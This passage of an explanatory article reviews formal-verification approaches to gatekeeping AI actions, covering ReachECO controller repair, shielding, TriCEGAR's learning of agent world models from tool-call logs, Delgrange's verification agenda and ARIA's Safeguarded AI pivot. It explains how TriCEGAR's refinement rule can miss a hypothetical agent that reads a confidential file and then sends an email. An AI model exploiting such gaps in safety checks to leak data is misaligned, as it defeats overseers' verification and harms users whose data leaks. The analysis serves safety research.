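Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends and that a controller it certifies is safe, given a sound model of the machine. The procedure repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks. Because the boxes over-approximate what the machine can do, some failures may be false alarms. ReachECO doesn't refine the boxes to remove these false alarms, so it may replace an action that was already safe.

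Targeted refinement requires a model of the machine and a finite list of alternative actions. An AI system that writes text or code has far more alternatives, though it can suggest them itself. Some actions have no safer version that is still useful. For example, half the dose of a medicine may be easier to prove safe but may no longer work.

Training can also steer an AI system away from actions that are hard to prove safe. Dalrymple mentions shielding, a training method in which the system never tries actions that the verifier would reject. The system looks for the best result among actions that can be proved safe, so it may need fewer corrections later.

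### Learning a world model from an agent's records

Engineers can describe how a pump works, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent that uses software tools. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn one from records of an agent's behaviour. Their prototype logs each tool call with selected variables, such as how many files the agent has written. A decision tree then groups these records by the yes-or-no conditions that best predict which tool the agent will use next. The prototype builds a Markov decision process by counting how often one group follows another, and a model checker uses this to calculate probabilities of success and failure.

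The name refers to counterexample-guided refinement, but Koohestani and colleagues have not yet built the refinement step for probabilities. In their design, the tool treats a path to failure as spurious if no recorded run supports it, then splits a group to separate the behaviours it had merged.

This rule makes the method unsound as a safety check. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file in some runs and sends an email in others, but has never done both in the same run. If the groups merge these runs, the model contains a path from reading the file to sending an email. Standard counterexample-guided refinement removes such a path only if the agent can't follow it, whereas TriCEGAR's rule treats it as spurious because the agent hasn't followed it yet. The prototype also gives a probability of zero to every transition missing from the records. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that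 a successful verification covers the observed runs and may miss other behaviour.

The prototype also calculates the lowest probability of failure over all the tools the agent might choose. A safety limit requires the highest.

In a test with a simple file-handling agent, Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unusual balance of reading and writing. The tool detected both anomalies but raised many false alarms about the balance. They suggest that some groups were too broad, which refinement could fix. The tool may help warn people about unusual behaviour, but it can't establish that an action is safe.

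*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which an agent keeps a single world model for many tasks and verifies its behaviour as it learns. If the safety margin falls below a threshold, the verifier directs the agent to collect data or refine the model in the regions that matter. This is close to targeted refinement for a general agent.

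One of Delgrange's examples is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. This requires an estimate of how far the model can be trusted in each place. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data never change or that the agent has already explored everything.

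For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange suggests that a language model write small programs that describe how the environment works. A model checker would test each program against its specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. Delgrange expects some programs to be inconsistent, repeated verification to be slow, and errors to grow as the model or the specification drifts. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

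### ARIA changes course

ARIA revised its plan in May 2026. Nora Ammann, the programme's director, gives two reasons in the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected in 2024, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI systems to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

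The first application is now cybersecurity. Software suits formal proof better than medicine or social life does, because a program's instructions have exact meanings. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, which showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One was seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. But in the past, the work needed for such proofs has grown too quickly as systems got larger, and ARIA hopes AI can change this.

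Some of the planned tools could let later checks reuse earlier results. Ammann describes a database that would accept a theorem only with a proof and wouldn't recheck everything when someone adds a new fact. It would also store counterexamples from failed certificates for use in the next search. If many of a general AI system's actions depend on the same details, those details would need to be proved only once.

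Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of international agreement, so it isn't evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But ARIA also cancelled the part of the programme that was to train AI systems to build world models, search for proofs and control complex systems with verified guarantees. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. She expects that as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. She leaves open how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
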